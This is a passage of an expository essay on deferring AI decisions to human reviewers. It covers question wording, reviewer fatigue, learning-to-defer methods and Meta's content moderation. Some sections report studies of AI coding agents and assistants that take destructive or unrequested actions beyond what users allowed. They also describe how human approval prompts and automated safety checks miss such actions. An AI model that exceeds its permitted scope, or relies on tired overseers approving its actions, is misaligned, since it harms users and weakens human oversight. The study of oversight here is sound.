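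The main objection to withholding the model's leaning is that its advice may be good. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people rated ethical advice from GPT-4 as highly useful and of expert quality. A reviewer who never sees such advice may miss a consideration it contains. Much of the advice's value lies in facts and considerations, which the hospital can include in the case description without the leaning. The reviewer then sees the leaning at the second stage. This stage takes extra time, so when a kidney offer is about to expire, the hospital may have to use the reviewer's first answer.

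The message should also be truthful, so it should not state that the system has no leaning when it has one. "The system's recommendation will appear after you answer" is accurate, and reviewers are less likely to mistake it for a verdict than they are to mistake silence for one.

A model's leaning is not worth showing to the human if it depends on how the options are ordered or labelled. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral verdicts could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". A developer can test for this by swapping the order and labels of the options and running the model again, and can leave the leaning out of the question if the verdict reverses.

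### Changing the order and measuring flips

If every reviewer sees "accept" before "decline", any effect of the order biases all cases in the same direction. Randomizing the order removes this shared bias but does not help the individual patient, whose outcome may now depend on which order the reviewer saw. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* notes that effects of this kind would be incompatible with the values of a legal system, and a patient could object on the same grounds. With a panel, half the members can see each order, so the effects roughly cancel within the case. A single reviewer can read both versions before answering, though the first may still anchor their judgment.

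The flip rate is the share of answers that change when reviewers see the same case in reversed wording. For the disease problem, the reversal replaces lives saved with lives lost. For the donor, it could replace "Should we accept this kidney?" with "Should we decline this kidney?", so that "yes" means declining it. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that such reversals can also matter outside moral dilemmas. On two topics, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, people reported more support for a proposal when the statement they rated favoured it.

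Since people sometimes change their answers even when the wording stays the same, the hospital needs a comparison group. Suppose it repeats 400 questions with the wording reversed and 96 answers change, or 24%. It repeats another 400 in the original wording and 56 change, or 14%. The reversal accounts for about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5. With 100 questions in each group, the margin would be about 11 points, too wide to rule out the possibility that the reversal had no effect. At five minutes an answer, the larger test takes 67 hours of review.

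The hospital should also record the direction of the flips. If 48 answers change from accept to decline and 48 change from decline to accept, the reversal may be unsettling reviewers without favouring either answer. If 90 of the 96 change to decline, the wording is pushing reviewers towards one answer, and the hospital should rewrite it.

Asking the same person twice can understate the effect of wording, because the first wording influences the answer to the second, as it did for Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants. A long interval would weaken the memory of the first answer but leave more time for real changes of mind. Alternatively, the hospital can give each wording to a different random half of its reviewers and compare how often they accept. That avoids this influence, but it does not show which reviewers or cases are most sensitive to the wording.

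When a hospital asks a reviewer about the same real case twice, the second answer may come too late. A reviewer who approved the donation on Monday may decline it when asked with the wording reversed three weeks later, after the operation. The hospital can use past cases with the names removed so that staff don't have to reconsider a decision they can no longer change, but reviewers who know that nothing depends on their answer may give it less thought. If a decision can wait, the hospital can ask again before acting and send any case where the answer changes to a second person, who reads both wordings.

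## What the number of deferrals does to reviewers

A well-worded question helps only if the reviewer reads it. Recent experiments give reasons to doubt that a reviewer's hundredth answer of a shift is as good as the first, yet most deferral rules are based on the assumption that it is.

### One dangerous command per session

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code asks for permission before running commands or changing files on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured.

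Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In an automated check, a language model blocks actions it classes as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. This check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate did not fall in longer sessions. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

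In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to say no. Plans come up less often and each one covers more decisions, which may be why people read them.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would not have lost any of their own work if a command had destroyed a file. Anthropic also doesn't say that it randomised the position of the dangerous command. People who click quickly may get through more prompts, which would make long sessions look worse than they are. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that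 the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through.

People did much better in another experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of errands. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or refuse each action in turn blocked 59.6% of these. They saw plain descriptions instead of code, and far more of the prompts deserved a refusal. The rate also varied widely by action: 79% refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% refused to let it phone the airport.

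Cutting the number of prompts did not help in a session this short. A second group saw only 10 prompts, because a model had already approved 8 legitimate actions, and the group blocked 53.9%. A third group could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up.

### Five times the reviewing for a tenth of a catch

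Suppose a long coding session produces 100 prompts, 10 of them dangerous. A filter could send the programmer 20 prompts, including 6 of the dangerous ones, and let the rest through. At the early catch rate of 17%, the programmer would catch 6 × 0.17, or about 1.0 dangerous prompts. If the programmer reviewed all 100 and half of the dangerous ones came late, when the catch rate is 5%, the programmer would catch 5 × 0.17 + 5 × 0.05, or about 1.1. That is about 0.1 more dangerous prompts caught for five times as much reading.

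This extrapolates beyond the data, because each tester was shown only one dangerous command, and someone who has just caught one may look harder at the next. Filtering alone also achieves little in this example, since about nine of the ten dangerous commands get through either way.

Sending more cases to a reviewer can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 cases, sending the reviewer 72% of a set of 125 actions let 22% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 39% through. This result follows from the assumed decline in reliability, and the simulation doesn't test how fast real reviewers tire.

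There is evidence of the problem outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports about AI agents. In 80 of these, users had switched the review prompts off, some to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft's view that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to people. This would reduce the load, but on value questions someone would still have to decide which actions count as high-impact.

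### Experts who stop listening

Too many prompts can also make people ignore the machine. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites research on clinical decision support in which clinicians who received large numbers of recommendations developed alert fatigue and accepted fewer of them. It also cites a study of radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using the AI's input altogether.

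Its own experiment tested whether an adviser that sometimes withholds advice can prevent this. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, giving their own answer first and then seeing the AI's response. For one group, the AI always gave advice. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions out of the middle four. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

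Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, selective advice raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People's self-rated skill predicted how they responded, but their actual accuracy did not.

Selective advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance rather than made the experts more receptive. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always got advice accepted it 57% of the time at first, but this fell to 41% during the session, although all the advice was sound. Among experts who got selective advice, acceptance went from 61% to 67%. The researchers attribute the difference to mental effort, which the second group rated lower, but they estimate that reduced effort accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point gap.

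The coding testers approved almost everything, while these experts increasingly kept their own answers. Both problems could occur in the same hospital. A senior ethicist who sees the machine's leaning on every case may start to ignore it, while a new colleague may miss it when it is absent. The hospital would therefore need to check how senior and new reviewers respond before choosing how often to show the leaning.

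### Deferral that tires the judge

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, build tiredness into L2D with a method called FALCON. Write n for the number of cases the judge has taken in a session. The judge's accuracy w first rises as they warm up and then falls:

w(n) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (n/a)², for n up to a

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(n − b))), for larger n

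Here, a is the workload at which accuracy peaks, b is the workload halfway through the decline, and k is the steepness of the decline. In one of their example curves, for a session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90% and reaches almost 100% after 10 cases. It is still 98% after 50 cases, then drops to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

When reviewers tire, each handover affects the later ones. Suppose a reviewer is right 90% of the time when fresh and 80% after taking one case, while the model has an 85% chance of being right on the first case and 60% on the second. An ordinary learning-to-defer rule hands over both, because the reviewer is more accurate on each, for an expected 0.90 + 0.80 = 1.70 right answers. If the model keeps the first case and hands over the second, the expected total is 0.85 + 0.90 = 1.75. It can be worth keeping a case the reviewer would decide slightly better, so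 that the reviewer is fresh for one where the model is much less accurate.

FALCON learns such a policy by trial and error in simulated sessions. At each step, its input is the current case and the number of cases the judge has already taken. It earns a point for each right answer, whether the model or the judge gives it, and training keeps the number of deferrals within set limits.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four image collections with simulated judges whose fatigue curves varied. Averaged over all levels of coverage, its accuracy was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. When they trained and tested the methods on one fixed fatigue pattern, the advantage was 5.0 points for a judge whose accuracy collapsed within 80 cases and 0.8 points for one who barely tired.

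They also gave the simulated judge a curve from a study of people reading mammograms, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best, but no real person received a deferred case. The method also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that judges don't recover during a session. A conversation with a frightened donor probably tires a reviewer more than a routine form does, so the number of cases would be a poor measure of the load.

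Real people may not tire so predictably. Mou and colleagues examined records of 2,571 people who each labelled 200 small photographs. Only 18 lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second half of the session. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse. Another's accuracy fell to about 15% for a short stretch and then recovered.

The researchers picked three annotators whose accuracy varied markedly over time and replayed their real answers. Their method, which tracks an expert's recent accuracy, beat standard L2D by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. In the simulated version of this test, most of the gain came from what the system learned in training about how an expert's accuracy changes over time. Withholding all later feedback on the expert's answers lowered accuracy by less than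 0.4 points.

That is encouraging for value questions, where feedback is scarce. A hospital could compare each reviewer's answers with a panel's at different times of day, fit a curve to the results once, and use it without checking every later case. But training still requires a standard for correct answers, and a reviewer who departs from the panel late in the day may have changed their mind rather than grown tired.

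### When most of the cases look alike

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where a collapsed lung appeared in about 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed-lung cases. Models have lower confidence on kinds of cases that were rare in training, so one kind can dominate what reviewers receive.

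Pesenti and colleagues tested how the mix of deferred cases affects reviewers by having 226 participants sort 150 galaxy images, all deferred by a learning-to-defer system, into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Participants weren't told whether their answers were right. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 90% non-smooth. People sorted 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when the mix was equal, but only 62% when 90% were smooth. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when those were the majority.

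Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and changed their answers to produce one. In an exploratory analysis of the lopsided groups, the longer someone had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. Accuracy did not fall over the 150 images, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

In visual search, however, people miss what they are looking for more often when it appears in no more than one case in ten. Pesenti and colleagues summarise studies that found this in laboratories, among trained airport screeners and in breast cancer screening.

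Reviewers of moral cases could make either mistake. When they search long donor files for a worrying sentence, they may overlook it if such sentences are rare. Judging whether a remark in plain view amounts to pressure is more like sorting galaxies, and a reviewer who has refused nine donors in a row may accept the tenth because ten refusals seem too many. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be mostly of one kind, which at least corrects the expectation of an even mix.

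It is unclear whether reviewing mostly hard cases makes people better or worse judges. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people felt more capable when they worked on deferred cases than on randomly chosen ones. But an old worry about automation is that people who no longer do the routine work lose the experience they need when they have to step in. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overseers of AI agents may eventually lose the skills to judge the agents' output.

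Hard cases about values give reviewers practice in weighing reasons. But a reviewer who sees only suspicious donor files may forget what ordinary family encouragement looks like and start to see pressure where there is none. Random audits of the cases the machine decided would show reviewers some ordinary families too.

### Signs of poor review when nobody sees the errors

A reviewer who wrongly accepts a pressured donor may never find out, because the operation can succeed and the woman may not complain, whereas a programmer who approves a destructive command may find out within minutes. None of these studies tracked moral judgments over a long shift, so we can only infer that reviewers of value questions tire in the same way.

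Reviewers' confidence won't reveal the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed, but they often missed defects that gave no signal and remained highly confident. Most value questions resemble those defects, since a mistaken answer gives no signal either.

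Decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a new display for checking an AI agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. When Yan's participants approved each action separately, they spent less than eight seconds per action and still blocked most of the unrequested ones. A hospital can reasonably act on times too short for anyone to have read the file, such as ten seconds for six pages.

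The approval rate is more informative when the hospital has something to compare it with. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less often over time. A decline could mean that they are giving in rather than that the agent is improving. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than trust.

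A hospital could rule out a change in the cases by assigning them to mornings and afternoons at random. If reviewers accept 60% of 200 morning cases and 75% of 200 afternoon cases, the gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9. Something other than the cases has changed, but the figures don't show whether the morning or afternoon answers are better.

Consistency on repeated cases can mislead the opposite way, because a reviewer who accepts everything is perfectly consistent. As with reversed wording, the direction of the changes is more informative. If a reviewer sees some morning cases again in the afternoon and nearly all the changed answers go from "decline" to "accept", ordinary random variation probably doesn't explain the changes.

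Planted cases come closest to a real test, since the hospital knows the answer. It would have to use cases on which almost everyone agrees, such as a donor who states in her interview that she does not want to donate. If a tired reviewer misses one such case in ten, the hospital has a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss among 29 cases planted late in the shift. But a reviewer who misses only one in a hundred would also miss at least one in about a quarter of such tests, so a single miss justifies only a closer look.

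Passing the test doesn't prove that a reviewer is paying attention throughout. Of the 18 annotators whose accuracy fell sharply, 9 had passed the official attention checks, including the one whose accuracy fell to 15% for a while. Doing well on a clear case also doesn't show how well a reviewer handles an unclear one. The hospital must also make sure that nobody acts on a planted file, just as Anthropic made sure that approving its dangerous command had no effect.

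If several signs indicate the same problem, the hospital can shorten shifts or move people between tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends such rotation, as well as removing output targets and not assigning reviews to people who benefit from an approval. Under the last recommendation, a transplant surgeon who hopes to operate wouldn't review the donor.

### A machine to check the reviewer

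The main argument for an automated second check is that it doesn't tire. Besides the test with planted commands, Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved actions themselves, and in 2.4% of those that used the automated check. A language model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

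The check is weaker at judging what someone agreed to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user's request to tidy up some proposed changes did not authorise overwriting the project's history.

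The central question about the donor under family pressure is also whether someone's words amount to consent. A high catch rate on plainly destructive commands is therefore poor evidence that a machine could check the decision about the donor.

A more basic objection is that if a second machine can overrule the reviewer, a machine still makes the value judgment that the system handed over because the right answer was in doubt. The reviewer's name on the file hides this. If developers trained both machines on the same people's answers, the second would probably repeat the first one's mistakes.

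The hospital can reduce this problem by limiting what the check examines. The check could test whether the reviewer opened the donor's interview, or whether the form records "no sign of pressure" when the interview contains the words "I don't feel I can say no". If the check finds a problem, it returns the file to the reviewer or sends it to a second person, but it cannot change the verdict.

Even this limited power can steer decisions if the check covers only verdicts that go against the machine's leaning. Asking a torn patient again only after they say "wait" steers them in much the same way. If reviewers disagree with the leaning on 20 of 100 cases and change their minds on 30% of those, 6 verdicts move towards the machine and none can move away. The hospital should therefore also check some verdicts that agree with the machine, and record how many change in each direction.

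## How content moderation hands hard cases to people

Social media companies have run deferral systems for years. Software decides what happens to most posts and passes some to human reviewers, and users can appeal. Many of the posts that reach people raise value questions, such as how far a platform should tolerate angry political speech that sounds like a threat. No other working system defers value judgments on this scale, and European law now requires the largest platforms to publish figures about it.

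### The path of one borderline post

Suppose a user posts a photograph of a demonstration with the caption "Death to the minister". The caption could be a threat, or a slogan that nobody takes literally. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the European Union from January to June 2025, describes most of the steps such a post can go through.

Software first estimates how likely a post is to violate each policy. Depending on the estimate, it leaves the post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or sends it to a human reviewer. According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms usually set two thresholds and send reviewers the posts that score between them. Meta's software also moves a post up the review queue if the post could do serious harm or is spreading fast.

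A front-line reviewer then decides whether the post breaks a written policy and marks which one. Specialised staff give guidance on complex cases. The author can appeal if Meta removes the post, and anyone who reported it can appeal if Meta leaves it up. If the appeal fails, the user may be able to take the case to the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta set up to review its decisions. Users in the EU can also turn to a certified dispute settlement body or a court.

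| Layer | What it decides about the post | Power over the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Automated score | How likely a violation is | None |
| Automatic action | Leave up, demote, remove or send to a person | None, though engineers choose the thresholds |
| Front-line reviewer | Whether the post breaks a written policy | None |
| Specialist or policy team | What the policy means in an unclear case | Can rewrite it |
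| Appeal | Whether the first decision was right under the policy | None |
| Oversight Board | Whether the post should be on the platform | Can recommend a change |
| EU dispute body | Whether Meta should reverse its decision | None |

Only Meta's policy staff and managers can change the rule. Meta responds to each of the Board's recommendations within 60 days and decides how far to commit to it. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 and had committed to implementing 80% of them or exploring whether it could. By the Board's count in *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), Meta has implemented 75%.

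The EU dispute bodies have less influence. In the first half of 2025, Meta received 491 of their decisions about Facebook, and 295 went against the company. Meta implemented the decision in 32% of disputes.

A front-line moderator who receives a hard case takes over only part of the decision. The moderator can decide whether "Death to the minister" is a threat under the policy, but not whether the policy should allow such slogans. Research on learning to defer, by contrast, usually assumes that the person who receives a case takes over the whole decision.

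### How much the software decides alone

In 2023, Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, according to figures that Lykouris and Weng cite. That is about 130,000 posts a day for each reviewer, so reviewers could look at only a tiny fraction of them.

In Facebook's EU figures for the first half of 2025, the division of labour between automated systems and people varies by subject. The figures cover ordinary posts and comments, not advertisements or sales listings.

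| Reason for removal | Removals | Automated | Appeals | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 389,000 | 27% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 396,000 | 55% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 312,000 | 17% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 197,000 | 12% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 120,000 | 16% |
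| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% | 2.3 million | 35% |

Software removed nearly all the spam, while people made most of the removals for bullying and incitement, where a remark's meaning depends on who says it to whom. A deferral policy should produce roughly this split. If Meta removed the caption about the minister, a person probably made the decision.

The 81% is a share of removals, not coverage, because the table omits posts that the software scores as harmless and leaves up. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts removals for policy violations at less than 1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram, so coverage is almost certainly far higher than 81%.

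Meta listed about 7,900 reviewers for the EU's official languages across Facebook and Instagram. About 5,200 of them worked in Spanish or Portuguese, on teams that also covered other parts of the world. Another 4,600 reviewers worldwide handled material, such as nudity, that doesn't require knowledge of a particular language.

Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports 112 million removals for TikTok in the second half of 2025. That is nearly five times Facebook's figure for the first half of 2025, although the platforms may count removals differently.

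### What the published error rates leave out

Meta's main indicator of accuracy is the automation overturn rate, the share of automatic actions that it later reverses. For Facebook and Instagram together, the rate was 4.1%. Meta calls this an approximate indicator, because some reversals do not correct an error and some errors are never reversed. When users don't appeal mistakes, the system looks more accurate than it is. The rate also excludes harmful posts that the software wrongly left up.

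Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced in a quarter. Most of that content was never at risk of removal, so the error rate among removals could be much higher. If Meta removed 1% of all posts, and wrongly removed 0.1% of posts, one removal in ten would be a mistake.

Appeals are more informative, but they are also hard to interpret. More than half of the appeals over nudity succeeded, which suggests that the software often misjudges harmless pictures. Appeals over hateful conduct succeeded only 12% of the time. The original decisions may have been better, since people made about half of them. But a second reviewer who applies the same policy to the same words will tend to reach the same verdict, even if the policy is poor or both reviewers failed to recognize a joke.

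Outside bodies disagree with the platforms much more often. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's certified dispute bodies, ruled against the platform in more than three quarters of its decisions in the first ten months it reported on, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Some of these were default decisions, made because the platform hadn't sent the content. People who take a dispute that far also tend to have strong cases, so the rate is not a good guide to ordinary removals. Still, reversals are common in absolute terms. According to European Commission figures cited in Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*, platforms' decisions were overturned nearly 50 million times in two years.

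### The same rules in 24 languages

Meta applies one set of Community Standards everywhere, but the overturn rate for automatic actions on ordinary Facebook content varied by language, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. It was 10.7% in English, 18.5% in German, 20.6% in Spanish and 23.1% in Italian.

Staffing also varied by language. Meta had 635 reviewers for German, 135 for Polish, one for Maltese and none for Irish. Poland has about three quarters as many Facebook users as Germany, but Polish had about a fifth as many reviewers. Yet the Polish overturn rate, 9.7%, was about half the German rate. Automation may work better in Polish, Polish users may appeal less often, or reviewers with less time may reverse fewer decisions. A low overturn rate is therefore weak evidence that speakers of a language get good decisions. To compare languages fairly, Meta would have to give independent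 reviewers a random sample of decisions in each language, including decisions nobody appealed.

### Fewer people since 2025

In May 2025, Meta wrote that large language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas (WBHM, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*). Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would introduce more advanced AI systems wherever they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It would rely less on outside contractors, such as the moderators it hires through Accenture (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). People would still make the highest-risk decisions, including those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

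According to a Financial Times report cited in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta. The company planned to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the company expects to save billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that cost is the reason for the change.

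In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that some moderation teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They also said that the new systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Those counts don't show how many takedowns were wrong, and some of the rise may come from more people knowing about the group.

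Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. It also said that they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before.

Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 posts are clear and 100 are borderline. People make 45 mistakes on the clear posts and 30 on the borderline ones, for a total of 75. The software makes 20 mistakes on the clear posts and 45 on the borderline ones, for a total of 65. It makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on the borderline posts. Meta would need to publish separate error rates for borderline posts to settle the question.

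### Predicting when the model is wrong

As language models take over more human work, it becomes more important to know which of their answers to check. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model to predict whether a language model's moderation decision is correct. Its inputs include the probabilities the language model assigns to its possible answers and the confidence it states. The language model can answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition", and the last two also serve as warning signs. If the predicted chance that the decision is correct falls below a threshold, the post goes to a person.

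The first test of the method used 1,680 English texts about hate, self-harm, sexual content or violence. With GPT-4o mini as the moderator, the method sent 148 of about 900 test decisions to people. The best simple rule, which uses only the gap in probability between the model's two most likely answers, sent 331. The published costs imply that each approach caught roughly 100 of the model's errors, so the new method needed less than half as much human review to do so.

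The reported savings are less convincing. Bachar and colleagues price a review at about 64% of an undetected error, and report that their method cut the expected cost from $132 with the simple rule to $38. But 148 reviews at that price cost more than $80. The reported total is lower because their formula leaves out the price of each error a reviewer catches and also subtracts that price as a saving. If every review and every missed error is counted once, their method costs about $125 and the simple rule more than $200. Accepting the model's decision on every post costs $127, so at this review price their method is hardly better than having no reviewers.

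That follows from Chow's rule. If a review costs 64% as much as an error, only posts that the model is more than 64% likely to get wrong are worth reviewing, and few posts are that doubtful. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of an error on the business a platform loses when customers leave. Including harm to the people in the posts would raise that cost and justify many more reviews.

The results were weaker on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The method clearly lowered the reported cost for four of the nine language models tested and made little or no difference for the other five. All nine are older than the systems Meta introduced in 2026. Asking the models to reason step by step made them more confident without improving their calibration.

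The two "inconclusive" answers may be the most useful part for value questions. If the model cannot tell whether the photograph shows a peaceful crowd or a man with a gun, evidence is missing, and Bachar and colleagues would send the post to a senior reviewer. If the model has all the evidence but the policy doesn't cover slogans, they would use the case to update the policy. A front-line reviewer who received the second case could only guess what the policy team would want. But as Lail points out, these labels are only the model's reports. A platform would have to check a sample of them, because the policy team would get the wrong cases if the model reported a gap in the policy when it actually lacked information.

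### Reviewers who apply a rule they did not choose

Human reviewers avoid much of the difficulty of choosing a standard because a policy team has already written one. The team decides how to weigh free expression against the risk of violence and turns that decision into definitions and examples. The reviewer then has the narrower task of judging whether a post fits the definition.

Meta regularly audits random samples of decisions by both its software and its reviewers, and measures them against its own expectations for how people should enforce the policy. A reviewer who leaves up a slogan that the policy requires them to remove has made an error, even if they believe it should stay up. Meta's comparison between AI and people uses the same kind of standard, so "13% fewer mistakes" means closer agreement with Meta's rules, whether or not those rules are good.

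This arrangement gives learning to defer the consistent source of truth that Dang and colleagues require. It also makes human reviewers interchangeable, because their own politics should not affect the outcome. In practice, the outcome still depends on how they are trained. Meta's estimate of the prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta attributes the increase to changes in reviewer training and review procedures, which affected how people labelled the samples.

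The standard can also change suddenly. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would remove content about the conspiracy movement QAnon and the left-wing movement Antifa when it also contains signs of a threat. After such a change, people have to relabel the classifiers' training examples.

Written rules thus move the value judgment to an earlier stage, where fewer people take part in it. Users can read and criticise a published rule, which they can't do with a moderator's intuition. But rules can fail in cases their writers didn't foresee. If nobody on the policy team has thought of protest slogans, thousands of reviewers will remove them even though they are applying the rules correctly.

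### One verdict for many posts

Platforms reduce the work of human reviewers by reusing their decisions. When several people report the same content as illegal, Meta applies the original reviewer's decision to the duplicates, to avoid conflicting outcomes. Its matching software removes exact and near-exact copies of content that Meta has already found to violate a policy. Reviewers' decisions also become training examples for the classifiers that evaluate new posts.

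An Oversight Board precedent about one post can change the treatment of a whole class of political speech, as the Board's ruling on a post about protests in Iran did. After that ruling, the number of Instagram posts containing the phrase "marg bar Khamenei" rose by 29%, according to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026*. The phrase literally means "death to Khamenei", who was then Iran's supreme leader.

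Suppose 1,000 people post the caption about the minister, and reviewers split 60/40 over whether it is acceptable. If a different reviewer judges each post, about 600 stay up and 400 come down, although the posts are identical. A precedent treats them all alike and can take less of the reviewers' time. At a minute per post, separate reviews take nearly 17 hours of work, while a panel of nine that discusses the caption for an hour takes nine. The panel also has time to write down its reasons.

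Reusing a verdict as a precedent also repeats any mistake in it. If a reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, separate reviews of 1,000 posts produce about 100 errors. Applying one verdict to all 1,000 produces the same number on average, but has a 10% chance of getting every post wrong. Meta partly guards against this by monitoring how often users appeal and how often they win. If these rates are unusual for an entry in its list of known violations, it reviews the entry again.

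Deciding which other cases a precedent covers also requires knowing the reasons for the verdict. Matching software can find the same photograph or sentence, but it can't determine whether a ruling about a minister should also cover a mayor or a neighbour. If the slogan is acceptable because citizens must be able to denounce the powerful, the ruling probably covers the mayor and not the neighbour. A platform that stored only the verdict "leave up" couldn't make that distinction. On Hills's account, systems trained only on verdicts have the same weakness.

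### The price moderators pay

Handing a case to a person can harm that person. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement doesn't establish how common such harm is, and companies rarely publish figures that would. Meta acknowledges that the work can be difficult, and it requires its contractors to provide psychological support, including individual and group sessions and a 24-hour service, but its report gives no data on moderators' health. Critics have also objected to moderators' pay and conditions, especially at a contractor in Kenya that, according to Harrison Dupré, mistreated its staff.

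Estimates of the cost of human review usually leave out harm to the reviewer. Bachar and colleagues, for example, multiply review time by the hourly wage. Suppose the wages for one review count as much as 0.2 of an error, and the harm from looking at graphic violence counts as another 0.2. Under Chow's rule, the software should then decide any such case where its chance of error is below 40%, instead of 20%. Meta gives repetitive reviews of graphic content as an example of work for its AI systems, and sparing reviewers this harm is probably the best argument for using them.

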